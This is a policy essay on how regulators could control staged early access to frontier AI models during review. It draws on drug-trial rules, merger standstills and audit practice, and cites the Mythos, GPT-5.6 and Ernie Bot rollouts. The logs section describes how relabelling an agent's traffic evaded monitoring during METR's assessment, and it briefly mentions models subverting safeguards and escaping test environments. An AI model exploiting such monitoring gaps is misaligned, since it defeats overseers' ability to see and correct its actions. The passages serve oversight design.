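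A regulator that can name individuals can also write a narrower emergency order than the one Anthropic received. For two weeks, the June requirement barred the company's foreign staff from using the model without a licence, even if they were working on the safeguards that worried the government. Rozenshtein pointed out at the time that a control on foreign employees could exclude the researchers needed to fix the problem. A stop order should let the developer keep access for a short list of people working on the fault, whatever their nationality, with their use logged as in any other test.

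## Running a staged rollout while review is pending

Once a regulator has approved a list of early users, the developer will usually want to lengthen it. The developer can argue, often truthfully, that more users will produce more evidence, but it may also be launching the product gradually. The rollout is a trial if its size and length depend on a question the regulator needs answered, and a deployment if they depend on demand. The number of users doesn't distinguish the two, since a drug trial can involve 3,000 people and a commercial pilot only 20.

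### Trial phases, promotion and charging

US drug regulations generally divide human testing of a new drug into three phases (eCFR, *Phases of an investigation*). Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people, whom researchers monitor closely to learn how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works against a disease in up to several hundred patients who have it. Phase 3 includes several hundred to several thousand people and provides the evidence for weighing the drug's benefits against its risks.

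Drug trial phases can overlap, but the company normally exposes a larger group only after using a smaller one to answer an earlier question. According to the FDA, about 33 per cent of drugs move on from Phase 2 and 25 to 30 per cent from Phase 3, so only eight to ten of every 100 that enter Phase 2 get through both. Some of the others may fail for commercial reasons. Fewer AI models should fail, because a developer can repair a model between stages and a drug company can't repair a molecule. But if no stage ever leads a developer to delay or change anything, its rollout probably isn't testing much.

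eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* also limits what a company can gain from a trial. The company may not promote the drug as safe or effective for the use under study, distribute it commercially or "test market" it. The package must carry a warning that the law limits the drug to investigational use. Once the results appear sufficient to support an application for approval, the company may not "unduly prolong" the trial. AI developers would notice this last rule most, because software companies often leave a product in "beta" for years.

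The promotion ban allows scientists to publish their findings, but it covers informal sales talk. Mondaq's *Slow Down, You Move Too Fast* describes an FDA warning letter to a company whose then chief executive had promoted an unapproved drug in a video interview linked from the company's website. Such letters are unusual before approval, so enforcement may depend mostly on companies' own lawyers.

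A company needs the FDA's written permission to charge trial participants for its drug. It has to show that the drug could offer a significant advantage over existing treatments, that the trial's data are essential, and that it couldn't run the trial without charging because the drug is extraordinarily expensive to supply. Even then, it can recover only direct costs, such as ingredients and shipping, and not the cost of research or of a factory it built mainly for later sales. An independent accountant has to approve the calculation. If an AI developer normally charged $30 for a quantity of output that cost it $8 in computing, the same rule would limit the price to $8. The developer would then have little to gain from making the trial larger than necessary.

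### Expanded access for patients outside trials

Some patients are too ill to wait for approval and can't join a trial, perhaps because it is full or too far away. Expanded access lets them take the unapproved drug as treatment. The FDA must first find that the disease is serious or immediately life-threatening, that no comparable alternative exists, and that the possible benefit justifies the risk. It must also find that the treatment will not interfere with the trials that could support approval. Without this condition, patients might have little reason to enrol in a trial that could give them a placebo.

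The FDA requires more evidence as the number of patients grows. For one patient, a doctor must judge that the drug's probable risk is no greater than the disease's, and treatment is generally limited to a single course. For a medium-sized group, there must be enough safety evidence to justify a trial of about the same size, and at least preliminary evidence that the drug works. For widespread use against a serious disease, the FDA ordinarily expects Phase 3 data, and the company must be actively seeking approval. If many doctors make similar requests for single patients, the FDA may ask the company to combine them into one program, which prevents single-patient exceptions from adding up to a large rollout.

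In an emergency, an FDA official can authorise treatment by telephone, and the paperwork must follow within 15 working days. Companies must still report safety problems, and FDA's *Expanded Access* notes that the promotion ban still applies. With permission, a company can charge for expanded access for a year at a time, and the charge is again limited mainly to its direct costs.

An AI regulator should likewise separate trials, which inform its decision, from expanded access, which helps people who can't reasonably wait. A developer that wants early access for hospitals under cyberattack should have to show that the hospitals need it, but shouldn't have to present their use as an experiment.

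### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to a chosen group instead of releasing it. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to fix those flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

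Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in free use. After that, they would pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. Anthropic also promised that within 90 days it would publish what it had learned.

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was giving about 150 more organisations access to its Mythos model through Project Glasswing, which had started with about 50. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The new group came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet security requirements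 before getting access, as Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) also reported. But Anthropic declined to name the new partners, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders couldn't check how it had applied its criteria.

This group was well chosen for defensive work because when the maintainer of widely used software fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people without access to the model. But the access program wasn't a trial for releasing Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had said from the start that it didn't plan to make that model generally available. It intended to develop the necessary safeguards on a less dangerous model. The program also had no fixed end. In October, Anthropic moved the program's members into one of three tiers of a continuing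 program for security professionals.

A program like this resembles expanded access much more than a drug trial. Under a standstill obligation, a regulator should treat it as deployment to selected customers and ask whether those customers' need justifies an exception.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked it to start with a small group of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

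The preview began on 26 June 2026. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported 20 partners. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI expected to lengthen the list the following week. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government was "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. In its public statement, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government.

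The two sides also described the end of the preview differently. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad launch after further testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

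OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the preview as a test of whether the safeguards would limit misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their work. Twenty partners are enough to test the second. If the filters wrongly block 2 per cent of legitimate requests, a sample of about 3,000 unrelated requests would normally measure that rate to within half a percentage point. Twenty partners could supply that sample by sending 150 requests each. In practice the regulator would want a larger sample, because requests from the same partner tend to resemble one another, but it wouldn't need thousands of customers.

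Trusted partners are a poor sample for the first purpose, since officials and developers choose them for being unlikely to attack anything. Two weeks without incident at 20 reputable companies therefore reveals little about what criminals could do with the model. OpenAI had better evidence from testing that didn't require any customers. It had used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attacks against its own safeguards, and outside experts continued to attack them during the preview.

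Altman later said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the government, but he gave no details (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the changes came from the partners' experience, the government's tests or OpenAI's own work, or whether the model would have been dangerous without them. A regulator that permits a rollout as a trial should require the developer to report what it learned and what it changed as a result.

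### Ernie Bot

Baidu began an invitation-only trial of Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, according to KrASIA's *Baidu’s Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch* (2023). The National's *Baidu's ChatGPT-like Ernie bot leads public release of generative AI apps* (2023) reported that the waiting list grew to about 1.2 million before Baidu stopped disclosing figures. That figure counts people who asked for access, and Baidu may have admitted far fewer.

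By early July 2023, Baidu had put its ERNIE Bot app on Apple's Chinese store. Anyone could download it, but only approved testers could use it. TechNode's *Baidu launches free ERNIE Bot app for iOS* (2023) reports that Baidu told local media the app would "facilitate better testing". The Chinese internet regulator had not yet licensed any generative AI product, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese online search giant Baidu’s Ernie Bot joins iFlytek’s Spark*. In June, Baidu had promoted its latest model by citing a state-run newspaper's test in which the model beat ChatGPT. A ban on promoting unapproved models, like drug law's ban on promoting unapproved drugs, would have stopped Baidu from advertising that comparison, although researchers could still have published the test.

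Nearly all of this trial came before China's clearance rule, which took effect on 15 August, according to Bloomberg's *Baidu Among First Firms to Win China Approval for AI Models* (2023). Douyin Group, formerly ByteDance, is a closer test of the rule because it announced on 17 August, after the rule took effect, that it was starting external testing. Its product was among the first eight to win approval, and KrASIA's account doesn't suggest that anyone treated the testing as a breach.

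Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said public release would bring in "massive valuable real-world human feedback" and help Baidu improve the product much faster. An invited trial has the same commercial value on a smaller scale. Baidu could use the feedback to get ahead of competitors even if the regulator never received it as evidence.

Chinese regulators can now also test a model themselves before launch. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 and found that developers create test accounts for provincial officials. If the officials are dissatisfied, the developer adjusts the model and they test it again. The lawyers expected these tests to focus on political and other content, but the method would work for other risks too, and it requires no outside customers.

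Business customers remain a gap in the rules. According to Bit Wise, the heavier burden on public products may lead companies to sell to businesses or launch abroad while they wait. AppInChina, a consultancy that sells help with registration, says in *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* that officials judge limited customer deployments case by case. A rule with a numerical threshold would make it easier for developers to plan a private pilot.

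| Model | Limited access | Users | Who chose them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | From 7 April 2026 | About 50 organisations, rising to about 200 from June | Anthropic, in consultation with the US government | No general release planned; members joined a continuing program in October |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July 2026 | About 20 partners at first | OpenAI proposed them and the government cleared them | General release |
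| Ernie Bot | 16 March to 31 August 2023 | Not disclosed; about 1.2 million on the waiting list | Baidu | Public release after official approval |

### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, testing a high-risk system in real-world conditions works much like a clinical trial. The company's plan must describe the test's aims, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring, and the national authority must approve it, though approval is sometimes given by default. The company also registers the test in an EU database.

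The test can last only as long as its aims require, up to six months. The company can extend it for another six months if it first notifies the authority and explains why. Participants must generally give informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their personal data. Police tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would defeat the purpose of the test, provided the test doesn't harm the participants.

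Qualified people have to oversee the test, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard any decision the system makes. For example, an employer testing a system that ranks job applicants must be able to ignore the ranking and reconsider anyone the system rejected. This second requirement makes the test much easier to end. It would also exclude some uses, such as letting an AI agent send payments that nobody can recall.

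The company must report any serious incident. It must also fix the problem immediately, or else suspend or end the test. The authority can demand information, inspect without warning and stop the test.

Article 60 is a good basis for an early-access rule, but it limits the number of participants only to what the plan proposes, and it doesn't forbid the company to charge. A company could therefore run a sizeable paid service for up to a year if the authority accepted a generous plan or failed to read it in time.

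### California's driverless-car permits

California separates testing from deployment more sharply, partly by whether passengers pay. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a human driver ready to take over, another for testing without a driver, and a third for deployment. Under rules that took effect in 2018, a company that carries passengers for a fee, or makes its cars commercially available outside a testing program, counts as deploying them. A company with only a testing permit could offer the public free rides, and had to report any collision within ten days. Passenger services also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, which similarly distinguishes free pilots from paid service.

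Uber tried to avoid the first step, getting a testing permit. On 14 December 2016 it began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without one. Uber argued that its cars were not autonomous under California law because an employee sat behind the wheel and monitored them constantly. The DMV ordered it to stop the same day, and a week later revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber moved them to Arizona, which didn't require a permit.

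An AI developer could similarly claim that a model is only assisting its staff, and so isn't in use, because a person checks every answer. California's rule worked against Uber because it depended on the technology in the car, and because the DMV had a simple way to take the cars off the road. The rule didn't stop Uber from continuing its tests in another state.

In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while the employee assigned to monitor it was looking at a phone. The lack of a permit does not fully explain the death, because the California testing permit Uber had obtained a year earlier would have allowed a similar test with the same kind of human supervision. A permit makes a trial safer only if the regulator checks that the safeguards work in practice.

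Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, went through the stages properly but still had its driverless permits suspended. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying that its cars posed an unreasonable risk to the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. It left the permit for testing with a human driver in place. Because the permits were separate, the DMV could move Cruise back to an earlier stage without ending all its research.

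At the end of 2025, Waymo was the only company with permission to run a paid driverless passenger service in California. Amazon's Zoox was giving free driverless rides in San Francisco under a testing permit. Tesla was selling rides in the Bay Area with a human driver using its driver-assistance software, and had no permit to test without a driver. All three services looked like robotaxis, but California regulated them differently depending on whether a human was driving and whether the passenger paid.

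### Conditions for early access

An AI regulator could combine these precedents in a single permission. It should start with a cap on users that counts people and requests as well as organisations. A cap of 20 organisations would do little to limit use if one of them could pass the model on to 5,000 customers. Quartz reported that one route into the GPT-5.6 preview was Amazon's Bedrock, a platform through which many businesses use AI models. The developer should also justify the cap by explaining what it hopes to learn and how many users that requires.

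The regulator should publish the criteria for choosing users before the developer chooses anyone. The number of people an attack could affect, which Anthropic emphasises, is a reasonable criterion for defensive access. A trial needs a more varied group, because results from large technology companies may not hold for a small clinic with one part-time IT worker. If more qualified organisations apply than the cap allows, a lottery would be fairer than allocating places through private conversations with the developer. Security may sometimes justify keeping the users' names confidential, but the regulator should have the full list and publish the number of users in each industry.

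Access should be free by default, because sales are the clearest sign of deployment. But large models are expensive to run, and a strict ban on charging would favour developers who can afford to give away $100 million of use. Letting developers charge for direct costs, as the drug rule does, is a better compromise. They should not be able to recover the lost profit elsewhere, for example by giving early access only to customers who sign a three-year contract for their other products.

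Users need to know that the model has not been approved, what the reviewers are still investigating and how to report a problem. The people a system affects may not be its users. If a clinic tries out a model that sorts patients by urgency, the doctors will know about the trial, but the patients bear most of the risk. The regulator should therefore require the patients' informed consent, as Article 60 generally does, and not accept a notice in the terms of service as a substitute.

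The developer should report serious incidents within a few days and stop the affected use until it has dealt with the cause. It should also send regular counts of users, requests and refusals. Without those totals, the regulator can't tell whether five incidents came from 1,000 uses or from a million.

Every permission needs an end date on which access stops automatically. For most models this should be no later than the end of the review, including any extension, because a trial that continues after the review is effectively a product release. A regulator might allow longer access for defenders, but the developer should then have to show again that the defenders need it.

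The regulator should have to expressly approve each expansion, based on the results so far. Project Glasswing went from about 50 organisations to a planned 200 in eight weeks. A program that started with 50 and kept growing at that rate would reach 3,200 after 24 weeks, though no single step would look like a public launch. The first small pilot could begin by default if the regulator missed its deadline, but later expansions should not, because a larger group is harder to cut off.

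### Defenders, favourites and refusal

The best argument for early access is still that defenders need a head start. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If that forecast was roughly right, keeping the model from everyone would have wasted time that defenders needed. Anthropic's partners found 10,000 flaws, which is substantial evidence of the benefit, though the figure comes from Anthropic and doesn't show how many of the flaws were repaired.

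The difference matters because, according to Anthropic, flaws are now found faster than partners and software maintainers can verify, disclose and repair them. Another 150 organisations with the model will find more flaws, but the public is safer only if someone fixes them. A regulator deciding whether to allow an expansion should therefore ask how many of the first group's discoveries have been repaired, and whether the new members can get the flaws they find fixed.

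Early access also gives the chosen companies an advantage over their competitors. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is very good at programming, so a software company that uses it to check code for flaws could also use the model to write new products. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners. If its competitors had to wait, JPMorganChase could truthfully claim to have safer systems. Limiting partners to defensive work would reduce this advantage but not remove it. Requiring them to share any flaw they find in common software with its maintainer would extend more of the benefit to people outside the program.

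Favouritism is more worrying when the government helps choose the partners. Tannenbaum (2026), in *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, advises companies to approach the agencies early if they want to be chosen as trusted partners under the June order, which sets no criteria for choosing them. That is sensible legal advice, but it shows that without published criteria, access depends partly on how good a company is at asking for it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the previews of the unpublished framework.

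The Center for American Progress describes a more troubling hypothetical, in which the government secretly approves one political party as a trusted partner before an election and refuses the other. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. But critics told Roytburg and Nolan that customers whom officials denied access to GPT-5.6 had no published standard to cite and no way to appeal. A statute could solve much of this by requiring officials to give written reasons and letting rejected applicants challenge the decision in court. Only emergency access, where a few days matter, would need a faster procedure.

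Even a fair program makes it harder for the regulator to refuse approval, because some organisations that rely on the model for security work will be right that withdrawal leaves them exposed. Before the first account opens, the developer and regulator should agree on which results would end the rollout. These might include one escape from a test environment, or a safeguard that outside testers defeat twice in the same way. The regulator would still face complaints, but it would be applying a rule that every participant had accepted in advance.

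California's suspension of Cruise shows that a regulator can withdraw a system that already has paying customers within 22 days of an accident. But a Cruise car had seriously injured someone on a public street, and residents could take a Waymo or an ordinary taxi instead. A regulator would find it much harder to withdraw a model from 200 hospitals and power companies over a bad laboratory test, before anyone had been hurt.

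## Keeping the system removable and detecting early use

A regulator that allows early use of a model must be able to end that use. This is hard if the developer has retired the old model or trained other products on the new one. If some of the use was secret, the regulator won't know whom to cut off. Merger authorities face both problems when companies combine before a review is over.

### Keeping merged companies apart

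Companies in the United Kingdom can generally complete a merger without waiting for the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). If the CMA reviews a completed deal, it normally starts with an initial enforcement order. This is the British form of a hold-separate order, which keeps two businesses apart so that the merger can still be undone. According to the CMA, the order requires the companies to keep competing as they would have without the merger and prevents further integration. Clifford Chance's *Competition and Markets Authority fines Facebook £50.5 million* (2022) notes that the CMA considers the effect similar to a mandatory standstill.

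The companies must send the CMA regular compliance updates, and a monitoring trustee often oversees them, according to Wilson Sonsini's *CMA levies record fine on Facebook*. The trustee is an independent person or firm that the company pays but that reports to the authority. Merging companies can also protect sensitive information by combining a clean team with a "clean room", which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes as an isolated physical or digital space that logs access and from which nobody can remove material.

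Facebook (now Meta) completed its $400 million purchase of Giphy, a library of short animations, in May 2020. The CMA issued its order on 9 June, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Facebook fined over £50 million by CMA* (2021). Facebook twice failed to overturn the order in court. It left required information out of its compliance reports and changed its chief compliance officer twice without permission. In October 2021 the CMA fined it £50.5 million. The previous record fine for breaching such an order was £325,000, according to Simmons & Simmons' *CMA fines Facebook £50.5m* (2021).

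The CMA did not have to prove that Facebook had integrated Giphy, because the order required the reports and withholding them was itself a breach. An AI regulator needs the same rule for access logs, because a developer that has used a model early may find it easier to leave a gap in the log than to explain an entry.

The CMA eventually made Meta sell Giphy, and Shutterstock bought it in 2023 for $53 million. Giphy was still separate enough for another company to take over, but the order to hold it separate had not preserved its price.

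### Illumina and Grail

Illumina, the gene-sequencing company, agreed in September 2020 to buy Grail, a developer of blood tests for cancer, for $8 billion. The deal did not meet the EU's turnover thresholds, and the companies had not notified any member state of it. The European Commission took the case anyway in April 2021, at the request of France and five other countries. Illumina closed the deal that August, during the review.

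The Commission then ordered interim measures to keep the companies apart, according to the European Commission's *Procedures in Illumina/GRAIL* (2022). Independent managers had to run Grail in its own interest, and the companies could not share confidential information outside their ordinary dealings as supplier and customer. Illumina had to keep funding Grail, and Grail had to plan to operate without Illumina. The Commission prohibited the merger in September 2022. In July 2023 it fined Illumina €432 million, about 10 per cent of its annual turnover and the legal maximum. Grail's own fine was a symbolic €1,000, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU high court hands Illumina consolation prize*.

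Illumina never had to pay the fine. On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had no jurisdiction over the merger, because it could not accept referrals from countries that lacked the power to review the deal themselves. The Court did not find that closing early was harmless, but Norton Rose Fulbright explains that the ruling removed the basis for the prohibition, the divestment order and the fine. Three days later the Commission formally withdrew its enforcement decisions, including the interim measures, according to MLex's *Enforcement decisions in Illumina, Grail deal formally withdrawn, EU watchdog says* (2024).

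Illumina had already spun off Grail in June 2024, keeping a 14.5 per cent stake (Illumina, 2024). Nearly three years after the purchase, Grail could still stand alone as a business. The EU measures probably helped, although American authorities had also been trying to undo the deal.

The case shows the risk of relying on an unclear power to bring systems below a threshold under review. The combined trigger proposed earlier would let a regulator include a model that falls below the computing threshold but has dangerous abilities. If the statute did not clearly grant that power, a developer could ignore the standstill, convince a court that the regulator lacked jurisdiction, and escape every order that followed.

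### Five duties for an AI developer

An AI regulator could turn these measures into duties that apply whenever it allows limited use of a model. The duties would be based on an analogy, because merger authorities developed the measures for businesses with their own managers and customers.

| Duty during the review | Main cost | What it cannot reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the previous model running | Computing capacity and staff for two models | Decisions people have already made with the new model |
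| Keep the new model's outputs out of other training | Lost training data, and labelling of outputs | What staff have learned, and copies that partners hold |
| Keep the weights in a named environment | Less capacity and slower work | A theft that has already happened |
| Record every user and integration | Paperwork and some loss of privacy | Any past use |
| Rehearse withdrawal | Planned interruptions | Work that already depends on the outputs |

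The first duty costs little if the trial is small. Suppose the previous model needs 1,000 chips to serve all of a developer's customers, and 5 per cent of the traffic moves to the new model. The developer has to be able to recover about 50 chips, which it can use for interruptible work in the meantime. The cost is higher if the developer had planned to shut the old model down, because engineers must keep fixing its faults and updating its safeguards. The old model also cannot take over tasks that only the new one can do, so early users should have to show that they can complete essential work without the new model.

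The ban on training with the new model's outputs depends on labeling those outputs. If an engineer accepts 40 lines of code from the model and rewrites half of them, a month later nobody will be able to tell which parts came from the model. The developer could instead mark every file that an early user changes and leave those files out of training data until the regulator decides. This would also exclude some entirely human work, and it would not help if a training run had already used the outputs.

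To keep the weights in a named environment, the developer would list the data centres and machines that hold a copy, and everyone who can read the files, and would need permission to add to the list. A partner that hosts the model on its own cloud would count as another location. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* identifies well-resourced states among the attackers who might want a developer's weights. Keeping fewer copies gives such attackers fewer targets but leaves the developer with fewer places from which to serve users and recover from a breakdown.

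The register of users should record what each one does with the model, which software sends it requests, and which system will take over if access ends. A hospital might connect the model to its appointment system for a trial, and six months later another department might build a billing tool on the same connection. If nobody updated the register, the developer would learn about the billing tool only when access ended and the tool stopped working.

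Rehearsals would test the register and the previous model together. Customers had no chance to rehearse when the government's order took Fable 5 offline. Before each expansion of a trial, the developer could switch the new model off for half a day, with warning, and count the users who could carry on. If the hospital's staff could not book appointments, the regulator would have a good reason to delay the expansion. Half a day is too short to reveal every kind of dependence, since staff who stop practising a skill lose it over months, but it is a better test than a written plan.

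### How authorities discover early use

Merger regulators often find evidence of gun-jumping while they are already reading the companies' papers. American companies that notify a large deal must submit certain documents written to help their officers and directors assess it. European officials can demand emails and search offices. These papers can show both what the companies did and why, as the advisers' warnings about gun-jumping did in *Altice*.

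Some companies reveal the early step themselves. In a press release quoted by Legal Dive, Illumina announced that it had closed its deal and argued that the EU had no jurisdiction. Facebook's purchase of Giphy was also public, and the gaps in Facebook's reports alerted the CMA to the breach. Press coverage can help regulators detect early steps, as it did in *Altice*. Published accounts of the American cases describe the conduct in detail but contain little about how the agencies first learned of it.

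Internal use of an AI model seldom comes to light in these ways unless the developer discloses it, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the 2026 testing incidents. Regulators could get evidence comparable to a merger file if a statute required the application to include board papers, launch plans and staff instructions about the model. For example, a message telling 300 engineers to move to the new model on Monday would show that the developer was putting it to use rather than testing it.

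### Logs and computing records

Server logs are the most direct evidence of early use. They can show which account sent a request, when, and which version of the model answered. They may not show why the request was sent, so the regulator would also have to check whether the answer was used only in a test or also in a live product.

A log can also be incomplete without anyone meaning to deceive. During METR's assessment at Anthropic, the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Changing a single setting gave an agent's traffic a different label, so it bypassed the monitoring, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues. METR considered the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Another bug left the work of subordinate agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day of METR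 finding it.

Regulators could look for such gaps by sending requests of their own. An inspector might submit 50 harmless requests through different tools and offices, then check whether all 50 appear in the log. If four are missing, the inspector knows which routes to investigate. The developer should also copy each log entry to an outside store as soon as it is written, so that neither its staff nor an AI agent can quietly alter the only record.

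Computing records are harder to falsify, especially if the developer rents its chips and the cloud provider keeps its own records. Suppose a developer with 10,000 chips reports that 8,500 were training a model and 1,000 were serving approved ones. If the provider's records show 9,900 chips in use, the regulator can ask about the other 400. This check detects only large-scale use. A few dozen chips might be enough for 200 engineers who send occasional requests, and the regulator could easily miss them in the total. METR also compared several developers and found that some track internal computing much more thoroughly than others.

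### Reports from staff

An employee can explain what the logs leave out, such as whether a manager disguised ordinary work by calling it an "evaluation". But employees see only their own part of a company, and a report may reflect a misunderstanding or a grudge. The regulator should treat a report as a reason to check the records.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added AI whistleblower protections to the state's Labor Code for certain employees who report a serious danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the definition of catastrophic risk starts at 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. An engineer who knows only that colleagues are using an unapproved model could hardly show a danger on that scale. The engineer also could not report the early use as a breach of a standstill, because SB 53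 does not contain one.

The law also leaves out people who are likely to notice early use. According to the California Assembly, legislators removed protection for contractors while discussing the bill. LawAI says that outside evaluation firms have no protection from retaliation, even if they help a government investigation. An approval statute should protect anyone who reports suspected early use to the regulator in good faith, including contractors, evaluators and employees of partner companies.

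Whistleblower protection is of limited use if the office that receives a report can't assess it. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* reports that California's attorney general planned to hire an AI expert, and argues that secure, anonymous channels and prompt replies would help. A report of early use could simply name the model, the team and the date, which a regulator could compare with the access log the same day.

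### Outside auditors

Auditors can compare several kinds of record and report whether they are consistent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited time to continuous checks that should still work if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. It finds that even the best outside assessments so far lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. Detecting early use calls for assurance near the top of that scale, because a developer that knowingly breaks a standstill has a reason to hide it.

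Illinois's yearly audit would usually come too late to prevent early use. If a 30-day review ended in February and the auditor arrived in November, the developer would have benefited from any early use for nine months. The audit could still support a penalty, and the prospect of a penalty might deter some companies.

Audits also need money and qualified people. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of tokens, which OpenAI paid for. California's legislature has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028. Certification may exclude incompetent firms, but an auditor that relies on the developer for computing credits still has a conflict of interest. A regulator could avoid this by charging all covered developers a fee and buying the computing itself. Johnson (2026) reports in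 *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that dozens of countries want mandatory audits, so the shortage of qualified auditors could worsen before it eases.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to its staff's. They are one of the five elements Amodei wants in frontier AI legislation, and Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, Amodei has promised them desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors.

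On-site evaluators matter because early use can start long before a developer submits anything for review. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An on-site evaluator could ask an engineer which model wrote a piece of code, then look at the account that requested it. Developers might also find it easier to show an evaluator sensitive systems on a supervised company machine than to send the same information outside the company.

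OpenAI's first arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce). Apollo will send six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards during training, testing and internal use, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviours such as deception. Both assignments concern how models behave, not whether employees have permission to use them.

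NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but welcomed the choice of partners and OpenAI's decision to act without being compelled. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This would help a regulator judge how much weight to give Apollo's findings, though it would not let Apollo inspect anything more.

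Evaluators can miss things even with generous access. Staff may censor themselves around evaluators or move a conversation to a channel the evaluators can't see. A small team cannot watch every office, and evaluators who work beside a company's employees for years may become reluctant to accuse them. METR's investigators at OpenAI could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that developers' promises of access do not ensure useful results. To detect early use, the evaluator needs a specific assignment, such as checking every account that can reach the new model against the list of permitted users each week.

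Other industries give inspectors a firmer position. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate without a federal inspector present. An AI statute could give embedded evaluators the role of monitoring trustees. The regulator would approve them and collect their fees from the developer, which could not dismiss them or narrow their assignment. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious concerns to senior staff and the board first, and to government only if that fails. This is sensible for a weakness in a monitoring system but too slow for a suspected breach of a standstill, because the developer would have time to finish the work and alter the records. For a suspected breach, the evaluator should tell the regulator and the company at the same time.

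### The power to demand evidence

California's SB 53 does not make much of this evidence routinely available. Singer and colleagues, in their Carnegie report, describe the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Both descriptions can be true, because a state can have the power to investigate without regularly checking compliance. ARI's point matters more for early use, which may cause no visible harm that would prompt an investigation. Singer and colleagues also conclude that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluation and assessment.

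The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the companies' risk summaries, but according to LawAI it lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. The attorney general can investigate and sue, and a lawsuit lets the state demand internal messages and records. California's case against OpenAI may show how much the state can get this way. But litigation takes months at best, and the developer could finish training the next model in that time.

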